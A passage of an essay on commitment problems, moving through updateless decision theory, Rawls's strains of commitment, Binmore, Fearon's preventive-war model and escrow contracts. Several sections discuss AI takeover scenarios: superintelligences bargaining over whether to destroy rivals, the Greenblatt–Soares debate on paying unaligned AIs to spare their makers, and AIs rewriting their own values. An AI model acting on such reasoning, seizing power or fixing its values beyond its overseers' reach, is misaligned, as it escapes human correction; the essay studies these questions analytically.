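Two parties that reason in the same way do not need to predict each other, because whatever one decides in the strong role, the other would have decided too. So *g* is close to 1. In a mixed population, where a fraction *s* of possible partners reason as the party does and the rest always refuse, *g* equals *s*, and the party should pay if more than 58.5 per cent are like it. Wei Dai has pointed out the puzzle that a few ordinary agents hidden in a mostly updateless population do better than the updateless agents. When 90 per cent of the parties are updateless and pay, each of these can expect a utility of −0.035,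 while a hidden refuser can expect 0.168. The refuser has no reason to change how it decides, and good reason to avoid becoming similar to the others by accident.

Whether two parties' decisions are linked can also depend on whether the parties believe they are. *Anthropic decision theory*, which applies updateless reasoning to agents unsure which of several copies they are, describes "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to another's that are true if the agents hold them. If both parties in the example believe that they will decide alike, each sees that if it would refuse when strong, it would get nothing when weak. Both therefore pay, and their belief is correct. If both believe that their decisions are independent, both refuse, and nothing that happens contradicts their belief.

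Inspection would remove much of the guesswork about how the weak party would have acted if it had been strong. If the weak party is a program, the strong one can run a copy, tell the copy that it is strong, and watch what it does. This works only if the program has not changed since before the roles became known. A weak party that can rewrite itself has an incentive to become generous as soon as it learns that it is weak, and the test would then not show what the original program would have done.

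### An agent that does not know it is the strongest

Alexander had earlier put this kind of reasoning into a short story, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother*. A superintelligence wakes near the centre of a galaxy and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe. It expects an older one to destroy it, so it simulates that older one to negotiate a surrender. The simulated elder answers that it had the same fear when it woke. Only one superintelligence can be the first, and none has good reason to think it is the one.

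The elder describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, each of which may already have produced a superintelligence. If the two agree in advance that the stronger will protect the weaker's goals, each gives up a little to replace a 50 per cent chance of annihilation with near-certain survival. They exchange no messages, since each can work out what the other would accept. The elder then demands that the younger one also spare any species that might some day build a superintelligence, and the younger one accepts.

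A reader commented that the bargain depends on diminishing returns. An AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of filling the universe with them to a certainty of filling half of it. The farmers' promise also depends on diminishing returns.

The elder's argument also works on an agent that is still behind the veil of ignorance. The oldest superintelligence is the strongest but does not know it, so ordinary prudence is enough to make it careful. It would be tempted to renege later, if it searched the universe and found nothing older. Another reader made a similar point about the demand to spare young species. A superintelligence that exists already knows that nobody destroyed its makers, so it could make peace with every rival it meets and still conquer species that have not yet built a superintelligence. An updateless superintelligence would decide as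 though it did not know its makers had survived, but the story gives an ordinary one little reason to do so, apart from the elder's threat to destroy any that refuse.

### Why a selfish agent would want to rewrite itself

Decision theorists call an agent reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its values or its way of deciding. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) discusses whether selfish agents can meet this standard and considers three ways to build a selfish agent.

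- The agent may value only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
- It may have a fixed set of values that includes a detailed description of one particular individual, namely itself.
- It may begin by caring about everyone and then, with each observation it makes, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

An agent of the first or the last design refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger, and Dai concludes that neither design is reflectively consistent. Agents with fixed values avoid the problem, but people can't have been built that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

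A comment on the essay gives a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could become either copy, so he wants the chooser to give the other copy the two units. Once he has become the chooser, he will take the single unit, because "me" will then refer to him alone. He would therefore like to turn himself into a different kind of agent before he is copied.

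The strong party is in the egoist's position. Before the roles are known, "resources for me" covers both the party that turns out strong and the one that turns out weak. Afterwards the phrase covers only the strong one, so values with the same wording favour different outcomes.

Dai notes that an AI of the last design that rewrote itself would fix its values as they stood at that moment. If it did so before learning its role, it would keep caring about the case in which it is weak, and so would have reason to share with a partner suitably connected to it. Rewriting itself after learning that it was strong would make its narrowed concern permanent. It therefore matters that David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that an AI rewrite itself early.

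Dai thought people might respond differently. A person could decide that letting his values narrow was a mistake and restore his earlier ones. If he restored the values he had before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. Dai did not claim to know whether people should keep their selfish values, restore their earlier ones, or remain inconsistent.

### Insurance among civilisations

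The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Nate Soares have argued over how far updateless reasoning could protect humanity from its own AI. Suppose many civilisations, some in universes that can never make contact, each build powerful AI, and some lose control of it. Those that keep control could set aside a small part of their resources for what the rebellious AIs elsewhere want, on condition that those AIs spare their makers. The AIs would have to work out for themselves that the resources were coming. Nobody could force a surviving civilisation to hand them over, and by the time it did, it would know that it had not needed the insurance.

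Greenblatt held that everybody would want to sign before thinking further. He imagined planets whose inhabitants put their risk of a takeover at 50 per cent, but could discover by thinking harder that it was really 99.99999 per cent or 0.0000001 per cent. The inhabitants of each planet would rather make the deal first. When Soares objected that nobody lets a lifelong smoker with a huge tumour into a cancer insurance pool, Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten. He also compared the deal to one in a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of owning a galaxy. Many would gladly promise to give up a millionth of their galaxy if they got one, in return for excellent health insurance if they did not.

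Soares expected competent surviving civilisations to look for branches of their own history that had gone wrong and give up resources to rescue them, without having promised anything. He objected to Greenblatt's deal because of who would be in the pool. If the coin in a counterfactual mugging is a distant digit of pi, an agent can easily decide without using the digit, and loses little by doing so. Under Greenblatt's deal, a civilisation would have to decide without using its knowledge of how competent it is, which is harder because competence shapes all the reasoning that goes into the decision. Soares compared the offer to a contract that is void if you read the fine print or think about it too hard, and a competent civilisation would suspect a trick and think about it anyway.

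He also thought it would find better things to insure against. For example, it might contain a small group of rogues with some chance of launching an AI too early. It could work out what that AI would want and offer it a trade directly, which would be more useful than protecting strangers it knew little about.

Greenblatt answered that the deal does not require anyone to fool a more competent civilisation, because it can include only civilisations that look about equally competent from where humanity now stands. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85 per cent. Even in the worst tenth of cases where humanity lost control, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of these similar civilisations to keep it. He thought that was enough to cover all the others, because sparing a planet takes so few resources. Soares calculated that if one civilisation in a thousand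 survives and spends a millionth of its resources, and the AIs want a thousand times more to make up for distance and other factors, about a trillionth of a universe goes to saving the insured.

Soares still expected the sum to be negligible compared with other reasons an AI might have for keeping people alive. Other bidders might make the AI better offers, and aliens might trade for something other than what humans would want. He also suspected that the civilisations' failures were very strongly correlated, and civilisations that fail together cannot keep promises to help each other. This last worry seems to me the most serious, though it depends on how hard controlling AI really is.

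Another participant in the discussion replied to the argument about fine print that the party that has to honour the agreement would be an AI built by a successful civilisation, and that there is no obvious reason why this AI's reasoning should be tied to how competent its makers were. The AI could set aside what it knows about their competence, much as it could set aside a digit of pi.

The payment Greenblatt had in mind is also far easier to justify than the half unit in the example. If a civilisation values survival a thousand times as much as the premium, and losing control is as likely as keeping it, then a *g* of one in a thousand is enough. So an updateless agent that would never split its goods equally might still give up a millionth of them to spare somebody.

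### Which earlier beliefs?

Under the theory, an agent judges by its earlier beliefs, but the theory doesn't specify how far back to go. In the example, a party that uses its beliefs from when it had even odds of being strong finds the equal split worth having. If it uses its beliefs from last month, when it already thought it was 70 per cent likely to be strong, not sharing comes out better by 0.076. Both choices are updateless, and a strong party that wants to keep its goods will prefer the later date.

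Going back as far as possible creates other difficulties, as Abram Demski argues in *In defense of open minded UDT* (updateless decision theory). An agent that can learn about the world must start with some belief in many strange possibilities. Suppose it started out half expecting to find itself in a land of lizards who richly reward anyone who, elsewhere, would have acted on what he had learned. Its best policy would then be to refuse the counterfactual mugger on Earth to earn the lizards' rewards. Once it found itself on Earth, it would still follow that policy, even though it now knows it will never meet the lizards.

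Demski also imagines that the mugger returns every week and asks for $100 each time because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the mugger would have paid $10,000 every week instead. Under updateless theory, if paying is right in the first week, it is right every week after that. Demski suspects that many people who would pay happily at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week. An agreement to share year after year because of a single draw of roles puts the strong party in the same position.

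One possible remedy is for the agent to keep updating the earlier beliefs it decides from, so that it eventually takes account of every fact it has learned. Demski does not insist that rationality requires this. A party that followed this approach would pay for some time after learning that it was strong and then stop, so its partner could rely on it only temporarily. An agent that foresaw this would again have a reason to rewrite itself. One respondent to Demski doubts that the choice of starting beliefs is merely subjective and treats it as a task for philosophy. The respondent also sees nothing wrong with paying the returning mugger.

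### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

An agent may also discover that its earlier beliefs left something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). One driver, Alice, faces a predictor who moves first and foresees what she will do. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever she sees the predictor do, because the predictor foresees this and swerves.

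Suppose that some predictors are crazy and always dare. If the probability of meeting one is *c*, always daring is worth −10*c*, and swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1. Alice should swerve if *c* is above one in ten. But she doesn't think of crazy predictors until she sees the predictor dare, which she had believed impossible.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its original plan, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is more than one in ten, Alice swerves. A sane predictor can foresee this and dare, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general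 an agent can't guarantee both that it will follow the policy that looks best by its improved beliefs and that it will be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer the first and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

Open-mindedness gives the strong party a respectable reason to abandon the agreement. Suppose both farmers thought they had even odds of the better harvest, and neither considered that the soil on one side of the valley might be much richer. If the farmer on that side later concludes that he should have put his chances at 70 per cent all along, open-minded reasoning releases him from the equal split. He may be right. But he has a strong incentive to discover such considerations after a good harvest and to miss those that count against him, and his neighbour can't easily tell whether he is being honest.

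### Two updateless parties may still not agree

Even if these difficulties had solutions, two updateless parties would still have to settle on the same agreement. In the example with even odds, each party prefers any guaranteed amount above 0.866 units to no sharing. There are 2 units in all, so both gain from any split that guarantees one party between 0.866 and 1.134. Suppose that, before learning their roles, one party decides to share only if it is guaranteed 1.1 units, and the other only if it is guaranteed 1.05. Each may have had good reason to expect the other to give way. Together they require 2.15 units, so neither shares, and each is left with the −0.144 of the no-agreement outcome.

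*SUDT*, which sets out a simplified updateless theory, concedes that its author has no idea how to solve games this way unless they are very symmetric. The example is very symmetric, with identical parties and even odds, so an equal split is the obvious agreement. Parties with different goals, odds and opinions about what is fair have no such obvious agreement.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on formal models of updatelessness, argued in 2024 that updatelessness can even make bargaining harder. In Chicken, if one driver waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly, the other can safely drive straight. Each driver therefore wants to commit before learning anything that might weaken his resolve, and if both commit to driving straight, they crash. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can adapt to its situation, but the more others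 can influence what it does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that an updateless agent need not fear information, because it responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which acts should depend on which news. Agents that start with different beliefs will decide this differently, so they may fail to coordinate. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would come to share one version of updatelessness and find it easy to strike bargains on that basis.

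## Should the parties agree only to what the strong will honour?

The parties could choose the terms of their agreement with the later temptation to renege in mind. Before they learn their roles, they can ask which promises each of them would keep in every role, and make only those. Rawls imposes a requirement of this kind on the parties in the original position, and he calls the difficulty of living up to an agreement the "strains of commitment".

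### Signing in good faith

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agreement in the original position is final. Once the veil of ignorance lifts, nobody may renegotiate on the grounds that his position is worse than he hoped. The parties must also agree in good faith, each sincerely believing that he could uphold the principles willingly, not just grudgingly, wherever he ends up. According to *Strains of commitment* (2015), a reference entry on the idea, people must be able to stay committed to the principles for their whole lives.

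These conditions make the original position more than a bet. Some critics object that parties who all know and want the same things have nothing to trade, so there is no contract, only one person's choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the parties exchange commitments, much as the signers of the Mayflower Compact did when they formed one political body. A gambler weighs only the odds and the stakes, while someone who gives his word must also ask whether he can keep it. A person might accept a one in a thousand chance of slavery for a near certainty of riches, but he could not honestly promise to be a willing slave.

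Rawls uses this requirement against average utilitarianism, the principle that a society should maximise average well-being. Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be anyone, would pick that principle. Rawls's own principles guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, and permit inequalities of income and power only where these do the most for the worst-off (the difference principle).

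Suppose half of a society is strong and half is weak, and it can adopt one of three rules, which give people these levels of well-being.

| Rule | Strong | Weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Best for the worst-off | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest average with a floor of 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 5.25 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the first rule. Rawls thinks hardly any of the people left at 1 could uphold it without resentment, knowing that they are poor so that others can be richer still. *Strains of commitment* adds that any stability in such a society would come largely from coercion, false consciousness and alienation.

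The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, points out that this argument does not depend on Rawls's better-known one for the same conclusion. The better-known argument is that parties who choose once and for all, without knowing their chances, should follow the "maximin" rule and take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Waldron calls it precarious because at worst it just assumes that the parties dislike risk, and at best it relies on claims about how to treat a bet that nobody can repeat.

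The strains argument does not depend on a theory of betting. Rawls says the parties must be able to honour the agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case", and utilitarianism sets no limit on the sacrifice it may require of any one person. A party would therefore have to reject the first rule even if it liked its odds, however small its chance of being among those who could not bear the result.

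The same argument may not be enough to justify the difference principle. According to Pomona College's course notes *Rawls and a social minimum*, Waldron holds that finality and the strains of commitment favour a guaranteed minimum based on need. Another set of Pomona notes, *Social minimum*, describes how he tests this by letting the parties choose between Rawls's principles and utilitarianism with a guaranteed floor. Since the floor stops anyone from losing badly, the fear of losing gives them no reason to prefer Rawls's principles. If 3 is enough to live on, the third rule in the table passes the strains test and has a higher average than Rawls's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin does not settle this comparison either, and Rawls adds further arguments, including reciprocity and self-respect.

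### The strain on the best-off

Rawls worries chiefly about the people who come out worst. But the strong also give something up under the second rule. He says that treating people as ends means that we "agree to forgo" gains that do not improve everyone's prospects. In the table the strong forgo 4, getting 6 when they could have had 10, while the weak would lose only 3 if society moved from the second rule to the first. Whenever the two groups are the same size and society gives up the rule with the higher average, the losers lose more than the winners gain. So if strain meant only the amount of well-being a person gives up, the test would favour the utilitarian rule.

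Rawls's strains test finds the agreements that people would most resent, which need not be the ones they are most able to break. Under the first rule, weak people sacrifice their fundamental interests for others who already have more, while under the second, strong people give up an extra advantage on top of a life that is already secure. The strong party's burden is easier to bear, but if it could get 10 by ignoring the rule, it would still prefer 10 to 6, however comfortable 6 may be. The weak people at 1 may detest their rule and still lack the power to do anything about it.

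Rawls thinks the "sense of justice" counters the temptation to renege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a normally effective desire to do what justice requires. He thinks people normally have this desire and that just institutions strengthen it, because we become attached to people and institutions that look after our good and resent those that take unfair advantage of us. He argues that under his principles the better-off do not gain at anyone's expense, so everybody comes to support the arrangement. A strong citizen raised in such a society would keep the agreement, even if they stood to gain by breaking it, because breaking it would be unjust.

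The parties who choose the principles know, as a general fact of psychology, that citizens will have a sense of justice, though the parties do not act from one themselves. They also want to be capable of acting justly, because other people avoid anyone who is not. This reason resembles Hobbes's answer to the Foole, and it fails in the same way for someone strong enough to do without other people's trust. Rawls calls injustice by such a person unreasonable, but does not try to persuade them that it is irrational. He regards people with no sense of justice as either inventions of philosophers or sociopaths.

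Rawls's view may well be right about most people, but it leaves out the strong party in the example, which cares only about goods for itself. His remedy has to work during a person's upbringing, before he is strong, and it relies on institutions that are already just. It offers much less to two states or two strangers that never developed under the same institutions.

### Wanting a rule and wanting to obey it

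The economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg distinguished two interests that people may have in rules. A person's constitutional interest concerns which rules he would like his community to have, and his compliance interest concerns whether he does better by following a rule when it applies to him. A driver may want a speed limit that binds everyone, himself included, and still gain by speeding on an empty road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes social contract theories as models of our reasons for both endorsing and complying with rules. A veil of ignorance can show why people would endorse a rule without giving any of them a reason to comply.

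In the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units of goods, both parties have a constitutional interest in the equal split. Once the roles are known, the strong party's compliance interest is against honouring it. If the roles change with every harvest, a farmer who has just had a good one still has his constitutional interest, because he wants the rule in force next year even though he would like an exemption this year. A party that learns it will always be strong no longer has an interest in either having the rule or complying with it.

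The parties can narrow the gap by agreeing to a smaller transfer. Suppose they expect the strong party to have some sense of justice and so to gain 0.2 in utility from keeping its word. It will still refuse to hand over half a unit, because that would lower its utility by 0.405. An agreement to split equally therefore leaves each party with an expected utility of −0.144. But the strong party will hand over 0.27 units, which lowers its utility by just under 0.2. Counting only the goods, an agreement on that amount gives each party an expected utility of −0.027 before they learn who is strong, which secures about four-fifths of the gain from full sharing.

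Here the parties do better by promising only what the strong party will honour. But they have to guess in advance how much that is. If they promise slightly too little, they lose a little, while if they promise slightly too much, the weak party gets nothing.

### If anyone can demand a fresh draw

Harsanyi and Rawls both treat people as bound by what they would agree to behind the veil. Harsanyi relied on what he called moral commitment, and Rawls on a natural duty to comply with just institutions. The game theorist Ken Binmore identified this binding force as a difficulty for Harsanyi's model in *Social Contract I* (1989). In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he calls the reliance on such commitments wishful thinking. He objects that if people had them built in, it would be hard to explain why nearly all subjects who play a prisoner's dilemma for money stop cooperating after ten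 rounds or so.

He argues that the rule people choose behind the veil depends on whether anyone will enforce it. He agrees with Harsanyi that the parties will choose a utilitarian rule if an outside power enforces it. If nobody does, they will choose an egalitarian one, which in the simplest case gives each party the same gain over the no-agreement outcome.

Binmore keeps Harsanyi's assumption that people maximise expected utility, which Rawls abandoned. He also assumes, in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), that a government cannot simply act as the outside power, because its officials have interests of their own. And he assumes that people will cheat on the procedure for choosing a fair rule, as well as on the rule itself, whenever they can. The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment printed with that lecture, explains that Binmore models this by letting each party demand a re-run of the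 whole exercise if it does not like who it has turned out to be.

To see why that right matters, suppose two parties, each equally likely to be the strong one, can choose among three rules. The figures are gains in utility over having no agreement.

| Rule | Strong party's gain | Weak party's gain | Expected gain ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Equal gains | 5 | 5 | 5 |
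| Small transfer | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

With an enforcer, both parties choose the large transfer because it has the highest expected gain, 6. Without one, the party that turns out strong gains only 1 and can expect 6 from going back behind the veil under the same rule. It demands a fresh draw, as does whoever is strong after that, so the rule never takes effect. The small transfer fails because the weak party gains only 1 and can expect 4.5 from a fresh draw. Equal gains of 5 are the only outcome that gives nobody a reason to ask again. A party with 5 has no reason to seek a new round in the hope of agreeing on the large transfer, because it can foresee that the next strong party would reject that too. The lack of an enforcer therefore reduces each party's expected gain from 6 to 5.

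The right to a fresh draw rules out more than the right to walk away would. Under the large transfer, the strong party still gains 1, so it would prefer that rule to no agreement.

The draw in the original position is imaginary, however, and a second draw cannot make a strong party weak. As Binmore says, each person knows perfectly well who he is. Demanding a re-run amounts to denying that an imaginary draw has any authority over somebody who did badly in it, which is close to Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical contracts. It is therefore puzzling that the strong party should stop at equal gains, when it could ignore the procedure and insist on the small transfer.

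Binmore answers that fairness has the narrower task of helping people choose an arrangement without a fight, since two people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain many that leave both better off than no agreement. He thinks the original position is a stylised version of how people already make this choice, and that the practice evolved from food sharing among foragers who could not know who would come home with a catch. Sugden doubts that people do anything so elaborate. Drivers at a crossroads let the first arrival go first because they have learned to expect it of each other, and they do not need to imagine a bargain behind a veil.

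If the roles are permanent, Binmore's rule also gives the weak party nothing in the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units. Any transfer leaves the strong party below its no-agreement outcome, so the only possible equal gain is zero. Such a rule can divide what the parties produce by cooperating, but it can't get a strong party to give up what it would have had anyway. If the roles change every year, both parties expect −0.144 a year without an agreement, and equal gains lead to the equal split.

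Binmore thinks this brings him near Rawls's conclusion by a better route. He thinks Rawls should have kept ordinary decision theory and taken the strains of commitment more seriously, requiring everything about the original position to be self-enforcing. The resulting rule is the difference principle applied to people's gains over the no-agreement outcome instead of their whole shares. In the table, the equal-gains rule also gives the largest minimum gain.

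### Is it still a fair rule?

Rawls introduced the veil to stop the strong from using what he called their "threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Locke's social contract, whose parties know their own sex, wealth and class. Women and propertyless men might rationally agree to give up their political rights in return for the benefits of living under a government. Propertied men would gladly keep that agreement because it favours them, so it would pass if the only test were whether the strong will honour it.

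The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a milder form of the same concession in Rawls's own principles. Suppose a talented worker will produce an extra 10 units only if she keeps 6, which leaves 4 for the worst-off. The difference principle permits this, because the worst-off would otherwise get none of the 10. Cohen objected that she could do the same work without the incentive. The inequality helps the worst-off only because she would otherwise refuse to do the work, and someone who really accepted the difference principle would not refuse.

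Binmore's rule concedes more to the strong. It gives each person a "social index" and makes their gains proportional to these indices. Binmore expects the indices to change over time until the fair division matches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two people's gains. Two rational people would reach this division face to face, using whatever bargaining power they had.

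Suppose cooperation can give the strong party at most 12 or the weak party at most 6, and the parties can agree on any mixture of these extremes. With equal indices, the fair division gives each of them 4. Bargaining face to face gives the strong party 6 and the weak party 3. Once the strong party's index rises to twice the weak party's, the fair division also gives 6 and 3.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, observes that many people would find Nash's solution deeply unfair because it ignores how the benefits are distributed, and presents the original position as Binmore's way of adding some moral content. If the indices move as Binmore predicts, people end up with the same division they would have reached without the veil.

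Binmore would not regard this as a refutation. He is trying to explain the fairness norms people actually have, and he thinks they evolved to balance power, not to replace it. He advises reformers to ask which arrangements a society could sustain before asking which of those is best. The advice is sound for a weak party that has to choose now, because the large transfer gives it a claim to 11 that nobody will pay, while equal gains gives it 5. But a weak party can have good reason to accept unfair terms, just as someone can have good reason to hand a robber his wallet, so its acceptance does not show that the terms are fair.

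The largest transfer the strong will honour can also change. A stronger sense of justice or an enforcer would raise it. Parties who do not yet know their roles have a common interest in raising it. In the table, each would give up up to 1 unit of expected gain for a reliable way to hold the strong party to the large transfer.

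## How can the parties bind themselves before anyone knows who is strong?

A party that expects to be strong may badly need a way to bind itself to a promise if the other party can fight while the two are still evenly matched. If the other party could only wait for its share, the first party would seem to have no use for one, since it expects to do better without the agreement.

Suppose two states will divide a prize worth 100 next year. A war would cost each state 10, and the winner would take the whole prize. One state is growing, so its chance of winning is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 next year. If they fight now, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Both would do better to wait and split the prize 55 to 45 in the rising state's favour. But next year the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war, so it would have to accept almost any split the rising state proposed. It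 foresees that it will not receive the 45, so it attacks now. The rising state can then expect only 40 instead of 55, because it had no way to make its promise binding.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how preventive wars can happen even when neither state misjudges the other's strength or motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not a later attack. In his model the states divide a new prize every year, so the rising state can also try to prevent an attack by giving up all of this year's prize. Suppose each state values each year's prize at nine-tenths of the previous year's, and the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.5 to 0.9 as before. An even chance of winning every future prize is then worth five years' prizes to the declining state. Under peace it gets at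 most this year's prize and a tenth of each later one, so it attacks unless the damage from war would be worth at least four years' prizes.

Powell (2006) gives a general condition for such breakdowns. Bargaining fails if the payoff one side can secure by force is about to rise by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by force today. In the example, the rising state's secure payoff rises by 40, from 40 to 80, while the surplus is only 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. Even if the declining state could dictate next year's offer, it could keep at most 20, because the rising state could fight for 80.

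Powell also considers prizes that cannot be divided. War gives each state some chance of winning such a prize, but fighting is destructive, so both would prefer to draw lots at the same odds. But the state that loses the draw still has its army, and once it learns the result it can ignore the draw and fight, much as the lucky farmer can keep his grain.

Agreements not to attack can fail even when neither side is growing stronger. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the example above each state wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other does. Each can then expect 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both 60. Repeated dealings do not help the gunslingers, because one who is killed cannot retaliate.

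A rising state can sometimes do better by limiting its own growth. Suppose next year's bargain gives each state what it could expect from war, plus half of the 20 that peace saves. If the rising state limits its chance of winning to 0.6, the declining state will get 40, as much as it could get by attacking now. The rising state will get 60, whereas growing as fast as it can would lead to an early war and leave it with 40. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

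Fearon also finds some of this logic in the crisis of 1914. German leaders feared that Russia would keep growing stronger and would then press harder in the Balkans. Russia's leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep such a promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It claims that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk that a state will attack before a rival finishes building one.

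### Hostages and pledges

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed many ways of making promises credible. He observed that legal textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Without that right, a company could hardly borrow, since no lender could make it repay. In another example, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something that would let the kidnapper blackmail him or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in the kidnapper's presence.

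The victim has then given the kidnapper a kind of hostage. Rulers once sent their children to live at each other's courts to guarantee their promises. A hostage can be worthless to the person who holds it, as long as the person who gave it would lose more by forfeiting it than he would gain by breaking his word.

In the 1.5/0.5 example, each party knows before the incomes arrive that it will get at least 0.5 units. When they agree, each can therefore pledge the first 0.5 units of its income by signing them over to a holder they both trust. When the incomes arrive, the holder receives 0.5 from each party and gives the whole unit to the weak one, so each ends up with 1. The strong party never has to decide whether to hand over its half unit, because that income goes directly to the holder. The parties get full sharing in a single round, even though they care only about themselves.

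A pledge of this kind is less effective as the gap between the roles widens, because the strong party then has to give more while the amount that both parties are sure to have shrinks. The last two columns of the table show the guaranteed amount of goods that a party would value as much as its prospects before it learns its role.

| Incomes | Transfer needed for equal shares | Most that each can pledge | Shares after the pledge | Value ex ante without sharing | Value ex ante with the pledge |
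|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.866 | 1 |
| 1.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.917 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.436 | 0.6 |

The first row is the most unequal case in which the parties can achieve full sharing by pledging income alone. In the last row, they secure less than a third of the possible gain. They could do better if each also owned something else to pledge, such as land. The strong party would hand over the remaining 0.8 units to avoid losing land it valued more.

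In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, which he marks as preliminary and incomplete, Karaivanov (2026) studies escrow in a long contract between an insurer and a person whose income varies. An escrow is a sum that someone holds until the parties have met agreed conditions. Here the insurer's platform withholds a fixed amount, which cannot exceed the lowest income the person might have. The person gets it back as part of the payout after a bad year, but loses it if he quits after a good year. Karaivanov shows that when the threat of quitting would otherwise keep the insurance incomplete, even a small escrow improves it, and a large enough one makes it complete.

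In Karaivanov's numerical example, income is either 2 or 1 with equal odds, so full insurance means handing over 0.5 in a good year. If the person and the insurer dealt only once, the escrow would have to be 0.5. In the long contract, his condition for full insurance requires an escrow of only about 0.02, because someone who quits also loses his future insurance, and that loss is almost enough to keep him in the contract.

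The timing of the payment also matters. In an earlier version, Karaivanov's *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (2026) had the person pay before his income was known, which requires savings. In the later version, the platform collects part of the income as it arrives. This suits people without savings, but only if some of their income comes through a channel the platform can reach, such as a pension. Karaivanov suggests that "smart contracts", programs that lock and release funds automatically, could do this cheaply.

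He assumes that the insurer always keeps its word. If the holder of the pledges can walk off with them, the parties have only created a new strong party. Pledges may also fail if they make the holder stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a costly war that both wanted to avoid.

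Escrow also does nothing to stop people from lying about their incomes. If only the insured person knows what he earned, he can report a bad year after a good one and collect a payout instead of paying in. The platform withheld the same amount either way, so escrow does not change what he gains by lying. Karaivanov finds that escrow doesn't help either when people can both hide their income and quit. A contract that gives them enough reason to report a good year honestly also gives them enough reason to stay.

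The farmers would have the same trouble if their harvests were private. Each could hide some grain and report a ruined crop, and the holder would not know whom to feed. In the 1.5/0.5 example, each party can work out the other's income from its own, because the total is always 2. But the holder must also know each party's income, since otherwise both would claim to be the weak one.

### Paying in advance

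Ordinary insurance prevents customers from reneging by collecting premiums first, but a long policy gives them later chances to leave. Someone who bought life insurance at thirty and is still healthy at forty may be able to pay less at a rival insurer, while someone who has fallen ill will stay. The healthy customers are the strong party here, since the insurer needs their premiums to help pay for the sick.

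Suppose covering each customer costs the insurer 100 in the first year. In the second year it costs 100 for the half who stay healthy and 300 for the half who fall ill. If the insurer charges 100 in the first year and 200 in the second, the healthy leave for a rival that charges them 100, and the insurer loses 100 on every sick customer who remains. If it charges 200 in the first year and 100 in the second, it collects the same total, but the healthy have nothing to gain by leaving, because everyone paid for the risk of falling ill before learning whether they would.

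The economists Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri tested this idea on American life insurance contracts in 2003. All the contracts in their data required some payment in advance. Customers were less likely to drop the contracts that required more, and those contracts cost less overall for the same period of cover. This fits the theory that early payment keeps healthy customers in the pool. But paying early requires people to have money when they are young, and those who most need protection from bad luck later may have little to spare.

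### Courts, and a baseball player's bargain

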